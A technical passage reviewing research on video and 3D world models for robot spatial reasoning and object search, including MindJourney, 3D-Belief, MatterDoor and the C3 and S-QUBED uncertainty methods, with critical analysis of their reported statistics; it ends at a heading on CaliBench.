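*MindJourney* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to multiple-choice questions about photographs. It pairs a vision-language model with a video model that generates the views a camera would see as it makes short moves. From each position, the program tries stepping forward, turning left and turning right, repeating each move one, two or three times, which gives nine new views. The vision-language model gives each view two scores, one for how much it helps answer the question and one for whether to explore further in that direction. After up to three rounds, the vision-language model answers using the original photograph and the most helpful imagined views.

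On SAT-Real, a set of 150 questions about real photographs, this raised GPT-4o from 60.3% to 68.0%, GPT-4.1 from 67.3% to 82.6% and OpenAI's o1 from 74.6% to 84.7%. GPT-4o improved most on questions about the effect of the viewer's own actions (50.0% to 75.7%) and got worse on questions about moving objects (85.0% to 69.6%). Accuracy on real photographs peaked after two rounds and fell slightly after three. Yang and colleagues say it fell because the video model was trained mostly on simulated interiors and draws outdoor scenes badly once the camera has moved far from the original view.

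In *Probing the effectiveness of World Models for Spatial Reasoning through Test-time Scaling*, Jha, Mirza and colleagues (2025) examined whether the extra confidence is justified. They measured the entropy of a model's answers to 50 SAT-Real questions. Imagined views lowered it, but randomly chosen views lowered it even more than those MindJourney had scored as helpful. Some of the added confidence was justified, because random views also improved accuracy, from 41.3% to between 58.7% and 67.3%. However, Yang and colleagues report that the same model, InternVL3-14B, scores 59.3% on the same benchmark without imagined views, so the size of the gain clearly depends a lot on how researchers run that baseline. On MMSI-Bench, a harder set of questions about fine spatial detail, no way of choosing views gave a consistent improvement.

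Imagined views can also cause new mistakes, even when they raise average accuracy. *When and How Much to Imagine* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy on SAT-Real was 62.0% without imagined views and 66.6% with them. It would be 75.3% if the program could use them only when they led to a correct answer. Out of 150 questions, imagination therefore corrected about 20 wrong answers and made about 13 correct answers wrong. In one of the cases it made worse, the video model failed to preserve a white table that the question depended on. Imagining every time also took about 30 times as long.

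Yu and colleagues then had a model first decide whether the photograph was enough to answer the question. With InternVL3-14B, this method reached 68.0% accuracy with an average of 0.64 calls to the video model per question, compared with 66.7% and 12.34 calls for MindJourney. *Thinking with Novel Views* also supports using generated views selectively. In its 2026 experiments with GPT-5, generated views helped with spatial relations but hardly at all with general questions about a picture.

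### World-in-World and choosing where to look

Imagined views are safer to rely on when a robot uses them to choose its next real observation. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), several of whom also created GenEx, tested this in simulators in *World-in-World*. The agent proposes several plans, a video model generates what each would look like, and the agent carries out the best one and takes a new camera image before planning again. If the imagined view was wrong, the new image can correct it.

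The table compares a vision-language model alone with the best result after adding a video model:

| Task | Score | Alone | With the best video model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recognize a partly hidden object | Success, % | 50.3 | 64.8 |
| Reach the place shown in a photograph | Success, % | 35.4 | 46.5 |
| Explore a building and answer a question | Answer score | 45.7 | 48.6 |
| Handle objects with a robot arm | Success, % | 44.5 | 46.5 |

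The last column makes the results look slightly better than they are because it picks the best of many video models for each task. In the recognition and question-answering tasks, the agent also used generated views to support its answers, so these scores reflect both better exploration and this more doubtful use of imagined views.

For one video model, raising the average number of imagined futures per episode from 3 to 11 increased recognition success from 53.4% to 61.0%. Accurately following the commanded camera movement mattered more than image quality. Using panoramas, GenEx's main design choice, instead of an ordinary front view raised one model's success at finding its destination from 38.2% to 43.1% but lowered another's from 48.6% to 45.1%.

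Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelWorld*, avoided generated views for questions about hidden things, because a learned model would have to infer "the very information being sought". Their planner tries out camera moves in a simulator and gets the true view from each new position, which a robot on a real street could get only by moving. Accuracy on questions about partly hidden objects was 77.9% with this planner, compared with 57.9% when exploring one step at a time.

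## How 3D-Belief samples the unseen parts of a room

A robot looking for a mug in an unfamiliar apartment has to guess what is in the parts it hasn't seen. GenEx generates a picture of them, which a language model may then treat as if a camera had taken it. 3D-Belief, from researchers at Johns Hopkins University, Lambda and the University of Cambridge, builds a 3D model of the apartment in which every element is either observed or imagined, and it can generate several versions of the imagined part. The team published *3D-Belief* in February 2026 and a revised version with better search results in May.

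### A room made of 3D Gaussians

The model represents a scene as a large set of *3D Gaussians*, which are soft-edged coloured blobs. Each has a centre, a size, an orientation, an opacity, and a colour that can vary with the viewing direction. Each also has a semantic feature, a list of numbers that represents the kind of thing the blob belongs to. A graphics program can quickly render the set from any camera position, and the output includes a colour picture, a depth map and a map of the semantic features.

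The semantic features imitate those of CLIP, a pretrained network that represents images and text as numbers that can be compared. To look for a mug, the program compares CLIP's numbers for the word "mug" with those in the rendered map. Unlike a video generator, the model therefore doesn't need a separate detector.

### Training on pairs of images

Each training example is a pair of frames from the same video. The network receives one frame, the context, unchanged, and the other, the target, with noise added. It also receives both camera positions, and it predicts a complete 3D scene from these inputs. The program renders that scene from the target's camera position to get a cleaner estimate of the target image, then adds back a smaller amount of noise and repeats the step. When the robot uses the model, the target starts as pure noise, and different starting noise leads to a different room.

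Every denoising step passes through a 3D scene, so all views of one sampled room show the same sofa in the same place. The network estimates depth by comparing features between the two views at a range of possible distances.

The paper gives three losses, which the program adds up over both views:

| Loss | Formula for one view | What it compares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colour | $\lVert I(\hat o) - I(o) \rVert_2^2$ | Rendered and real pixels |
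| Semantics | $\frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \lVert S(\hat o)(u_j) - f(\pi_j) \rVert_2^2$ | Rendered features at *M* points, and CLIP's features for the real image patches around them |
| Depth, where known | $\frac{1}{\lvert V \rvert} \sum_{u \in V} \lvert \hat d(u) - d(u) \rvert$ | Rendered and measured depth at the valid pixels *V* |

The appendix to *3D-Belief* lists a different colour loss, absolute error plus a measure of perceptual similarity, which could change how often the model samples each possible layout. With squared error, later denoising steps can still produce each outcome as often as it occurs in similar training rooms. Absolute error favours the more common outcome, as it does in V-JEPA 2, so if a bed stands on the left in 70% of those rooms, the model may put it there in more than 70% of its samples.

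The researchers drew their training pairs equally from four collections of real and simulated interiors. For the search experiments, they trained one model on recordings from AI2-THOR, a simulator of furnished houses, and another on RealEstate10K, a collection of video tours of real homes.

### One update

Suppose the robot looks through a doorway and sees the foot of a bed. The Gaussians for the foot of the bed and the visible wall form the observed part of the scene, *z*<sub>o</sub>. In one sample, the rest of the bed, a wardrobe and a window form the imagined part, *z*<sub>i</sub>. Another sample might have a desk instead of the wardrobe.

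The robot then takes a step and records a new image, *o*. The program adds what this image shows to the observed part, discards the whole imagined part and draws a new one:

$$z^{t+1} \sim p\left(z^{t+1} \mid o^{t+1}, z_o^{t}\right)$$

The old imagined part does not appear on the right-hand side, so the wardrobe does not affect the next sample. 3D-Belief discards the old imagined part because it may conflict with the new image. Discarding it also prevents the false confidence that can arise with GenEx, because an imagined empty corner never counts as evidence that the corner is empty.

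### Resampling compared with reweighting

In the street-corner example, the robot *reweighted* a fixed list of hypotheses by using Bayes' rule to change their probabilities. 3D-Belief instead *resamples*, drawing new hypotheses after every image and storing no probability for any of them.

In an example with invented numbers, the program has drawn three versions of an unseen room, two kitchens and a bedroom, each with a weight of one third. The next image shows a strip of tiled floor, which has a likelihood of 0.6 in a kitchen and 0.1 in a bedroom. Reweighting raises the total probability of a kitchen to 0.92. Tiles are also common in bathrooms, but reweighting cannot add a bathroom to the three versions already drawn.

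If the robot resamples as soon as it sees the tiles, the new samples can include a bathroom. Suppose the correct probabilities are now 0.60 for a kitchen, 0.35 for a bathroom and 0.05 for a bedroom, and the model has learned them. Three new samples have a 73% chance of including at least one bathroom, but a 22% chance of all being kitchens, which would leave the robot with no record that a bathroom was possible. If it draws again without new evidence, the mix of rooms may change. The mix would vary less with a larger set of samples.

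Reweighting would also require a likelihood for the new image under each old sample. The program could render each imagined room from the new camera position and compare the result with the real image, but an imagined kitchen with the wrong colour of tiles would score badly even if the room really was a kitchen. Resampling avoids that comparison. If the observed part keeps all the relevant information from past images and the network has learned the right probabilities, each new room is a correct draw from the posterior.

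The general rule from which *3D-Belief* starts would not give a correct posterior. For a belief *b* over states *s*, it is

$$b(s^{t+1}) = \sum_{s^t} P\left(s^{t+1} \mid o^{t+1}, s^t\right) b(s^t)$$

In a static world, the new state equals the old one whatever the image shows, so this rule would leave every probability unchanged. It lacks the step that raises or lowers the probability of each old hypothesis according to how likely the new image was under that hypothesis. The program avoids this problem because it doesn't apply the rule directly, but its revisions depend entirely on what the network learned about how images relate to rooms.

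### Scoring routes through several possible rooms

At each decision, the search program samples three versions of the scene. If the robot has already seen the target, it heads there. Otherwise, the program picks a few points in unseen areas nearby and plans a path to each. It then renders what the camera would see along each path in the sampled scenes. It scores each path by how strongly the semantic map matches the target and how much new space the path would reveal. The robot follows the first few steps of the best path, takes new images and repeats the process.

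How the program combines the scores matters. Suppose two routes have these scores in the three sampled rooms:

| Route | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 | Average | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Down the hallway | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Through the living room | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Averaging the scores favours the living room, while taking the highest score favours the hallway. *3D-Belief* says the agent "selects the rollout with the strongest goal progress under uncertainty", which sounds more like taking the highest score. When the robot is looking for a mug, too much optimism leads only to a detour. At the street corner, the same rule would mean going whenever a single sample showed a clear road.

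### How closely the imagined rooms match the real ones

The researchers built a benchmark, 3D-CORE, from simulated houses where they know the position of everything. They compared 3D-Belief with a two-stage method that first generates video frames with a model called DFoT, then reconstructs a 3D scene from them with VGGT.

| Task | Number of tests | Measure | 3D-Belief | Video, then 3D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
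| Complete a partly visible object | 233 | Overlap with the true 3D shape | 0.318 | 0.243 |
| Complete a room from one view | 263 | Objects predicted correctly (F1) | 0.536 | 0.531 |
| Complete a room from one view | 263 | Overlap of free and occupied space | 0.442 | 0.110 |
| Return to the starting view after an imagined trip | 474 | Difference between first and last picture (lower is better) | 0.123 | 0.555 |

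The first row is for objects that are 55% visible. When objects are only 5% visible, the overlap falls to 0.083 for 3D-Belief and 0.064 for the two-stage method.

In room completion, the two models were almost equally good at predicting which objects a room contains, but 3D-Belief was much better at predicting where the robot could move. Both models have probably learned that bedrooms contain beds and lamps. A video model can draw that furniture convincingly in each frame, but small inconsistencies between frames can ruin the 3D reconstruction. 3D-Belief's score of 0.442 for predicting where the robot could move is an average of 0.648 for free space and 0.235 for occupied space, so it still often puts furniture in the wrong place.

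These scores compare an imagined room with the one real room, so a model that samples layouts in the right proportions can score lower than one that always imagines the most likely layout. If the bed is on the left in 60% of such rooms and on the right in 40%, a model that samples in those proportions matches the real room 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while a model that always puts the bed on the left matches it 60% of the time. A higher score on 3D-CORE may therefore reflect less varied samples.

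### Searching for objects in simulation and on a robot

In the simulated search, the robot started at a random place in a house that was not in the training data and had to find an object of a given type. The best competing agent was Gemini 3.0, a multimodal model that chose each move from the camera images without a 3D model of the scene.

| Agent | Success, % | Path efficiency | Time efficiency |
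| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3D-Belief | 59.2 | 39.1 | 40.2 |
| Gemini 3.0 | 45.0 | 37.8 | 41.5 |
| Video, then 3D, with Gemini 3.0 choosing goals | 26.1 | 24.6 | 23.4 |
| 3D reconstruction of seen areas only, exploring at their edges | 27.5 | 25.8 | 22.7 |

A failed search scores zero on both efficiency measures, and a successful one scores up to 100, depending on how direct or quick it was. Dividing the time scores by the success rates gives an average of about 92 for Gemini's successful searches and about 68 for 3D-Belief's. Gemini found fewer objects but found them faster. Perhaps the additional objects that 3D-Belief found took the longest to reach.

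The success rates correspond to 71 and 54 out of 120 searches. If the two sets of searches were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about 2 to 27 percentage points.

*3D-Belief* also tested whether sampling several hypotheses about the room helps. The success rate was 45.8% with three hypotheses and 35.1% with one. Both figures come from the paper's February version, in which the full system scored 45.8%, so they can't be compared with the later 59.2%. The 35.1% is not a whole number of successes out of 120, which suggests that the test with one hypothesis used a different number of searches. Even with more than 100 searches in each condition, a gap of this size could be due to chance. Removing the model's 3D geometry had a larger effect, reducing success to 17.5%.

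On a real Stretch robot in a mock apartment, 3D-Belief succeeded in 55.6% of searches and Gemini 3.0 in 23.1%. The robot had five possible target objects and three starting positions. Neither version of the paper nor the project page gives the number of trials. The smallest numbers that fit the percentages are 5 successes out of 9 and 3 out of 13. If those are the real numbers, chance alone would produce a gap this large in 3D-Belief's favour about 13% of the time. The robot needed a depth camera to set the scale of the imagined rooms, because a model trained on RealEstate10K learns shapes but not absolute distances.

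### MatterDoor and a hundred rooms behind a doorway

Image generators already contain a lot of information about how people furnish rooms. In *MatterDoor*, Bhattacharjee, Lu and colleagues (2025) used them to sample what lies behind a doorway without training a model of their own. A vision-language model first scores how plausible it is that the target object, such as a shelf, is in the room. If the score is high enough, an image generator produces up to 100 pictures that extend the view through the doorway. Other pretrained networks label the objects in each picture and estimate their depth, turning it into a labelled 3D room.

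A motion planner then looks for the path that succeeds in the largest share of the *N* sampled rooms:

$$\hat p(\text{path}) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\text{path reaches the object in room } i] \times \mathbb{1}[\text{path hits nothing in room } i]$$

Each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. The planner has to check both conditions in the same room. Suppose half the sampled rooms have a shelf on the left and a table on the right, and the other half have the reverse. A path to the left reaches the shelf in half the rooms, and no table is in the way in exactly those rooms, so its success rate is 0.5. Multiplying the two separate averages would give only 0.25. This is the same kind of error as the mismatched headlights in parallel sampling.

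Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested the planner in simulation on 173 tasks built from scans of real buildings:

| Planner's picture of the hidden room | Reached the object, % | Collided, % |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 generated rooms | 23.1 | 42.8 |
| One generated room | 4.1 | 97.1 |
| No generated room, object placed at random | 6.9 | 81.5 |

Planning with a single generated room was worse than planning with none, because the robot tried to pass through gaps that existed only in the generated room and hit real furniture. Using 100 rooms helped a great deal, although the robot still collided in more than 40% of the tasks. Each room takes about a second to generate, and checking paths in all 100 took 79 seconds on average, compared with 1.6 seconds for a single room.

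The paper also separates two sources of error in the estimated probability of success:

$$P\left(\lvert \hat p - p_{\text{true}} \rvert \ge D + \varepsilon\right) \le 2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$$

Here *ε* is an allowance for the limited number of samples, and *D* is the largest gap between the model's probability and the true probability for any event. With 100 sampled rooms and one path chosen in advance, *ε* can be about 0.14 at 95% confidence. A planner that picks the best of many paths needs a larger allowance, about 0.23 for 1,000 paths, because the top path may have scored well partly by luck. More samples reduce *ε* but not *D*. Nobody can measure *D* at a single doorway, because there is only one real room behind it.

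*D* is probably large in MatterDoor. Once the vision-language model has accepted an object as plausible, the program prompts the image generator to draw it. The object then appeared in 90.3% of samples in the main test, partly because the generator had been prompted to include it. Across the full benchmark, the vision-language model accepted about 107 queries for objects that were in the hidden room and 291 for objects that were not, so an accepted object was there only about 27% of the time. The samples may help estimate where a shelf would stand if the room had one, but they can't be used to estimate whether it has one.

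### Sampling floor plans and road layouts

For longer searches, a robot may need to know which rooms exist more than what each one looks like. In *3D Scene Graph Prediction*, Hu, Strader and colleagues (2026) represent a home as a graph of rooms, each with a type, an outline and walkable connections to other rooms. A diffusion model generates all three together, and a second model then furnishes each room.

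The network was trained only on complete floor plans of synthetic apartments. To complete a partly explored home, the program adds noise to the rooms the robot has already seen, matching the noise level of each denoising step, and substitutes them for whatever the network generated there. By the last step, the known rooms are back in their original form and the network has generated new ones around them. This method avoids retraining, but it only approximates the correct probabilities of the unseen rooms given the seen ones, because in the early steps the network receives very noisy versions of rooms whose layout is already known exactly. If the robot has seen only part of a room, the program merges the known outline with the generated one in a late step.

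Hu and colleagues come closer than the *3D-Belief* team to checking whether a model generates each possibility as often as it really occurs. They generated 1,024 layouts from partial floor plans and compared them with 1,024 real test layouts. Their model matched the real frequencies of room types more closely than a method that predicts the floor plan cell by cell (a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.004 versus 0.060), but it matched the number of rooms per home less closely (0.38 versus 0.10). Both comparisons pool all the homes, so a model could have the right total number of bathrooms but put them in the wrong homes. Hu and colleagues demonstrated the system on data from two real apartments and left its use in object search to future work.

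Earlier work sampled complete outdoor scenes from partial views. *Predictive World Models from Real-World Partial Observations*, a 2023 paper by researchers led by Nagoya University, describes a model that samples complete road layouts around a vehicle. Each layout is an overhead map whose cells are marked as road or not road. The sensors never capture the whole layout, so the model learns from what they record later as the vehicle drives on. Where the partial view determined the layout, a single sample overlapped with the true layout by 96.2%. Where it did not, the best of 32 samples closed 62% of the gap to a perfect prediction.

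A best-of-32 score measures coverage but is of little use for judging the model's probabilities. A model that draws the right layout 10% of the time has a 97% chance of including it among 32 samples, almost the same chance as a model that draws it half the time. The way this model learns would also provide a good test of its probabilities, because a vehicle can record what the model imagined around a bend and check it after the turn.

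### Untested frequencies and a world without motion

*3D-Belief* doesn't test whether the model's sampled rooms occur at the right frequencies, and the paper's measures of image quality can't be used to check this. On RealEstate10K, for example, 3D-Belief had a Fréchet video distance of 51, compared with 74 for the next best model (lower is better). This measure compares all the generated videos with all the real ones, so a model that drew beds in the right share of rooms overall could score well even if it drew them in the wrong rooms.

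The researchers could fairly easily run a calibration test like the one suggested for PSI's motion probabilities. They would do it in a simulator and sample about 50 versions of each unseen room, instead of the three the planner uses.

A more basic limitation at the street corner is that 3D-Belief, like GenEx, assumes a static world. Any car it drew in the side street would be stationary, because each Gaussian has a position but no velocity. The team lists moving scenes as future work. *Schrödinger's Navigator* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) aims to handle moving targets in object search by imagining several futures.

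Keeping everything the robot has observed works well for walls but is dangerous when applied to traffic. If the side street was empty when the robot last looked, it stays empty in the model until the robot looks again. The probability of a car should instead rise while the robot looks away. If a car turns into that street every 100 seconds on average, the probability that one has arrived passes the robot's 1% threshold about one second after the robot looks away.

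## How C3 makes a video model report where it may be wrong

C3, a method that researchers at Princeton University introduced in December 2025, estimates the probability that each small piece of each frame in a generated video is accurate. The video comes from a model that predicts what a camera will record while a robot arm carries out a given series of actions. 3D-Belief labels every part of a room as observed or imagined, but it doesn't estimate how likely an imagined part is to be right. A robot could use C3's estimates before moving because they come with the prediction, whereas surprise in Dreamer is available only after the next image arrives.

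A video model's mistakes can look convincing, so a robot needs to know where the video may be wrong. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) shows a generated video in which an arm reaches for a pot and a green object appears in its gripper from nowhere. In another, the arm picks up a carrot that was never there.

### A probe on the model's internal features

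The video model is a diffusion model that works on compressed frames, in which a few numbers stand for each patch of the picture. C3 adds a second network, the *probe*, which takes the features from the video model's next-to-last layer, the arm's actions, and the current denoising step. The probe returns a confidence between 0 and 1 for every "subpatch", Mei and colleagues' term for a single number in the compressed video.

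Older methods train several networks or generate several videos and measure how much they differ, which takes a lot of computation with a large video model. The probe estimates confidence while the model generates a single video. Training the probe does not change the video model, and video quality stayed about the same.

### What counts as accurate

A generated number *x̂* counts as accurate if it is close enough to the corresponding number *x*\* in the real recording:

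$$y = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } |\hat x - x^*| < \varepsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A confidence of 0.9 therefore means little without the threshold *ε*, because a loose threshold makes nearly everything accurate. The three variants of C3 handle the threshold differently:

| Variant | Output for each subpatch | Training loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed scale | One probability, for a threshold chosen before training | Brier score |
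| Multi-class | A probability for each of several ranges of error | Cross-entropy |
| Continuous scale | One probability, for any threshold the user enters | Brier score or binary cross-entropy |

Generating a finished video at every training step would take too long, so the program adds noise to a real video, has the model predict one denoising step and compares that step with the correct one. A partly noised real video still contains traces of what happened, but generation starts from pure noise, which contains none. Confidence estimates that are accurate in training may therefore not be accurate for finished videos, and only tests on generated videos can show whether they are.

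### Why the Brier score rewards honest probabilities

The Brier score is the squared difference between the confidence *q* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 or 0. Suppose the true chance that a patch is accurate is 0.7. The expected losses for a confidence of 0.7 and a confidence of 1.0 are

$$q = 0.7: \quad 0.7 \times (1 - 0.7)^2 + 0.3 \times (0 - 0.7)^2 = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21$$

$$q = 1.0: \quad 0.7 \times (1 - 1)^2 + 0.3 \times (0 - 1)^2 = 0 + 0.30 = 0.30$$

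The expected loss is 0.21 + (*q* − 0.7)², which is lowest when *q* is 0.7, the honest answer. Statisticians call a score whose expected loss is always lowest at the honest answer a *proper scoring rule*. Absolute error, which V-JEPA 2's loss uses, isn't one, so a probe trained on it would learn to exaggerate its confidence.

Cross-entropy is also a proper scoring rule, and replacing one with the other barely changed C3's calibration. Mei and colleagues prove that the confidence is calibrated if training finds the best possible probe. They add that this guarantee covers only situations like those in the training data.

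### Turning confidence into a heat map

The confidences apply to positions in the compressed video, so a person can't match them to the picture directly. To make a heat map, the program compresses solid red, green and blue frames, blends the compressed frames according to the confidence at each position, and decodes the result like any other video.

According to the project page for *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, blue marks areas that are probably accurate, green marks areas that are probably inaccurate, and red marks areas where the probe's result is inconclusive. In the published examples, red covers the invented carrot, a toy that changes shape after the arm grasps it, and the part of the scene hidden behind the arm. The hidden part is the closest of these cases to the blind corner.

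### Calibration on Bridge and DROID

Mei and colleagues trained C3 on two collections of robot recordings, Bridge and DROID. Bridge uses a WidowX arm, while DROID uses a Panda arm filmed from three camera views in a much wider range of places and tasks. They then tested C3 on 110 Bridge recordings and 83 DROID recordings that were not used in training.

To measure calibration, they sorted the predictions into 20 bins by confidence. In each bin *B*, they compared the average confidence with the share of predictions that were accurate. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

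$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \left| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \right|$$

The *maximum calibration error* (MCE) is the largest gap of any bin. For example, suppose 800 of 1,000 patches have a confidence of 0.9 and 85% of them are accurate, while the other 200 have a confidence of 0.5 and 70% of them are accurate. The gaps are 0.05 and 0.20, so the ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.08 and the MCE is 0.20.

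On DROID, where the team tested only the continuous-scale variant, the ECE was 0.073 and the MCE was 0.174. On Bridge, the paper's bar chart shows about the same MCE for all three variants. The fixed-scale variant had the lowest ECE, while the continuous-scale variant was slightly less well calibrated but works at any threshold.

Many of the calibration errors were on the cautious side, with Bridge patches at confidences between 0.3 and 0.7 tending to be accurate more often than their confidence implied. Calibration also depended on how the team generated the confidence maps. With diffusion forcing, which gives different frames different amounts of noise, the ECE rose to about 0.33 and the MCE to 0.554.

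An average gap of seven percentage points may be fine for a heat map, but it is too large to support a decision that depends on a 1% risk. The ECE also averages over all bins, so it doesn't show how reliable the highest confidences are, and a robot would act on those.

A low ECE can also come from a useless probe. If 90% of all patches are accurate, a probe that returns 0.9 for every patch has an ECE of zero, but its heat map is a single colour. The paper also reports how strongly confidence correlates with error. A coefficient of −1 means higher confidence always goes with lower error, and 0 means no relation. On Bridge, the coefficient was −0.373 for the fixed-scale variant and −0.172 for the continuous-scale one. The multi-class variant had a positive coefficient, the wrong direction, because few training patches had large errors. Its coefficient was −0.130 when the team limited the analysis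 to small errors. On DROID, the continuous-scale variant had a coefficient of −0.149.

These relationships are weak to moderate. In a separate comparison, Mei and colleagues generated several videos from the same input and used the variance among them to measure uncertainty. This variance had a correlation of 0.42 with error, slightly stronger than C3's −0.36 (the signs differ because variance measures uncertainty and C3 measures confidence). C3's main advantage over repeated sampling is therefore that it needs less computation.

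### Unfamiliar conditions on a WidowX 250 arm

The team also recorded 50 new trajectories with a WidowX 250 arm in a toy kitchen, ten for each of five changes from the Bridge data:

- New objects in the background, such as a skeleton
- Coloured or extreme lighting
- More clutter
- New target objects, or familiar ones in new arrangements
- A changed gripper, for example with a towel or a soft toy attached

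The generated videos got worse. Under extreme lighting, the video model shifted the scene's colours towards those in its training data, and the heat map marked the recoloured regions as uncertain. When the arm approached the skeleton, uncertainty rose around it.

Mei and colleagues describe the loss of calibration as very small. In the same passage they report an ECE of 0.0998 and an MCE of 0.171, but it is unclear whether these figures are for the unfamiliar conditions or the normal ones. They don't give separate figures for the five changes, and ten trajectories for each would be too few for a precise estimate anyway.

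The probe works from the video model's own features, so if those features are nearly the same for a strange object and a familiar one, it will return nearly the same confidence for both. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) likewise warns that uncertainty estimates are unreliable outside the training distribution, which is where a robot most needs them.

### Confidence in a prediction and weights on hypotheses

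C3's confidence is the chance that a generated patch will be close to what the camera records. Suppose a generated video shows a car in the side street, and the patches that make up the car have a confidence of 0.4. The other 0.6 might be the chance that the street is empty, or that the same car is half a metre further back, in which case the robot should still wait.

The earlier example with 204 possible frames shows how misleading this can be. If each frame is treated as one large patch and no two frames are close enough to count as a match, a perfectly calibrated probe would give 0.05 for each empty-street frame and 0.004 for each frame with a car, although the total probability of a car is 0.80. A robot that discarded every frame with a confidence below 0.01 would discard all the cars. A looser threshold for matching would count similar cars as matches and could give them higher confidence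 than the empty streets.

Any system that trusts generated video less when it differs from a recording risks penalizing a plausible outcome that happened not to occur. *HaWMPO* (2026) trains a network to give each eight-frame piece of generated video a "hallucination" score, which then adjusts the reward a robot learns from. The training scores come partly from comparing generated pieces with what happened after the same actions, so such an outcome can be scored as a hallucination.

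Huang's mixture model keeps the weight of each possible future separate from the spread of its details. At the corner, the car could have a weight of 0.625 and a large spread. C3 combines both into one number.

As with PSI's patch probabilities, confidences for separate patches don't determine the confidence for the whole frame. If 100 patches each have a 99% chance of being accurate, the chance that all are accurate could be anything from 0 to 99%. Checking how often whole outcomes occur requires a different test, such as *CaliBench* (2026).

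### Two reasons for the same low confidence

The probe can return the same confidence for aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Suppose a robot arm is about to push a tall bottle that is equally likely to fall left or right. The generated video shows it falling left, and the patches around it have a confidence of 0.5. This uncertainty is aleatoric. In another scene, the confidence is again 0.5, but the arm is about to push an object unlike anything in the training videos, so the uncertainty is epistemic.

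More training data would not help much with the bottle, so the robot should choose an action that works whichever way the bottle falls, or grasp it lower down. With the strange object, the robot could push it gently and observe what happens, or ask a person. *Toward Uncertainty-Aware, Physics-Grounded Human World Models* (2026) describes a similar division in robot learning, where learning programs either penalize epistemic uncertainty or seek it out to learn from it, while a robot's behaviour has to be robust to aleatoric uncertainty.

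In *TRIAGE*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) measured how much the distinction can matter. They disturbed a simulated robot arm by corrupting its sensor readings and by changing its physics, for example the friction. Their program detected bad readings by their distance from normal ones, and cleaned them up. It detected changed physics by the errors of five networks that predicted the next reading, and responded by making the arm's actions 30% weaker. When both disturbances were present, the arm succeeded in 80.4% of tasks if each signal triggered only its own response, 59.4% if either signal triggered both responses, and 44.6% with no response. Under every change in physics that the team tested, triggering both responses was worse than doing nothing.

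The clean-up step took fresh readings from the simulator's true state, which a real robot can't do. Both controllers had this advantage, so the comparison between them is fair, but a real arm would probably succeed less often. "Aleatoric" here refers only to faulty sensor readings, so the experiment did not include a case like the bottle, where the readings are fine but the outcome is uncertain.

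### S-QUBED and the attempt to separate the two

Two months before C3, three of the same researchers published S-QUBED, a method for separating the two kinds of uncertainty in models that generate video from text (Mei, Shorinwa and Majumdar, 2025, *How Confident are Video Models?*). It attributes aleatoric uncertainty to vague instructions. For example, "a cat doing something" fits more videos than "a cat napping".

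Given a prompt, a language model first writes ten more specific versions of it. Another network turns each version into a direction in a space where similar meanings lie close together, and the program computes the entropy of a distribution fitted to these directions. This is the aleatoric part. The video model then generates ten videos from each specific prompt, and the program measures how much those ten differ in the same way. The average over the ten prompts is the epistemic part. With *ℓ* for the original prompt, *Z* for the specific one and *V* for the video, the total is

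$$h(V \mid \ell) = h(V \mid Z) + h(Z \mid \ell)$$

This formula is not correct in general, because the right-hand side is the uncertainty about the prompt and the video together. Suppose the language model writes "a cat asleep on a sofa" half the time and "a cat napping on a couch" the other half, and both lead to the same videos. The choice of wording still adds one bit to the total.

The epistemic estimate can also be too high or too low. If a prompt describes every detail of a coin toss except the result, good videos should show heads and tails equally often, but S-QUBED would attribute that variation to lack of knowledge. In the paper's opening example, a request for a video of "Jeff Einstein" produced Albert Einstein. If all ten videos showed Albert Einstein, they would differ little, so the epistemic estimate would be low even though they showed the wrong man.

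To test S-QUBED, Mei and colleagues applied it to Nvidia's Cosmos-Predict2, using prompts from two collections of captioned videos. They measured accuracy by the similarity between the generated and real videos according to CLIP, and checked whether accuracy fell as uncertainty rose. To test each kind of uncertainty separately, they selected prompts for which the estimate of the other kind was lowest. All six correlations were negative, as they should be. The table gives the p-values, the probability of a correlation at least this strong if there were no real relationship:

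| Uncertainty | Panda-70M | VidGen-1M |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total | 0.001 | 0.101 |
| Aleatoric | 0.056 | 0.076 |
| Epistemic | 0.017 | 0.083 |

Only two of the six are below the usual limit of 0.05, both on Panda-70M and neither on VidGen-1M. The paper still concludes that S-QUBED separates the two kinds effectively.

The paper doesn't give the correlation coefficients, which would show how strong the relationships are. For the best result, the coefficient (Kendall's tau) can be roughly estimated from the p-value of 0.001 and the number of prompts. The paper's description of its sampling suggests about 1,000 prompts per collection, which would make the coefficient about −0.07. The size of the published set, about 40,000 videos at 100 per prompt, suggests closer to 200 prompts per collection and a coefficient of about −0.16. Even at −0.16, the prompt with the higher uncertainty would have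 the lower accuracy in only 58% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

S-QUBED would also misclassify the uncertainty at the blind corner. The robot's instruction, "drive across the junction", is clear, but the camera image is ambiguous. If some generated videos showed a car and others a lamp, S-QUBED would count the difference as epistemic, even if the model had learned the odds perfectly. A version for robots could replace the specific prompts with hypotheses about the scene, such as "a car is approaching" and "a lamp is faulty". It would need the right probability for each hypothesis, and there is no particular reason to expect a language model that rewrites prompts to supply it.

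## Testing imagined outcomes against known odds in CaliBench and PAWBench

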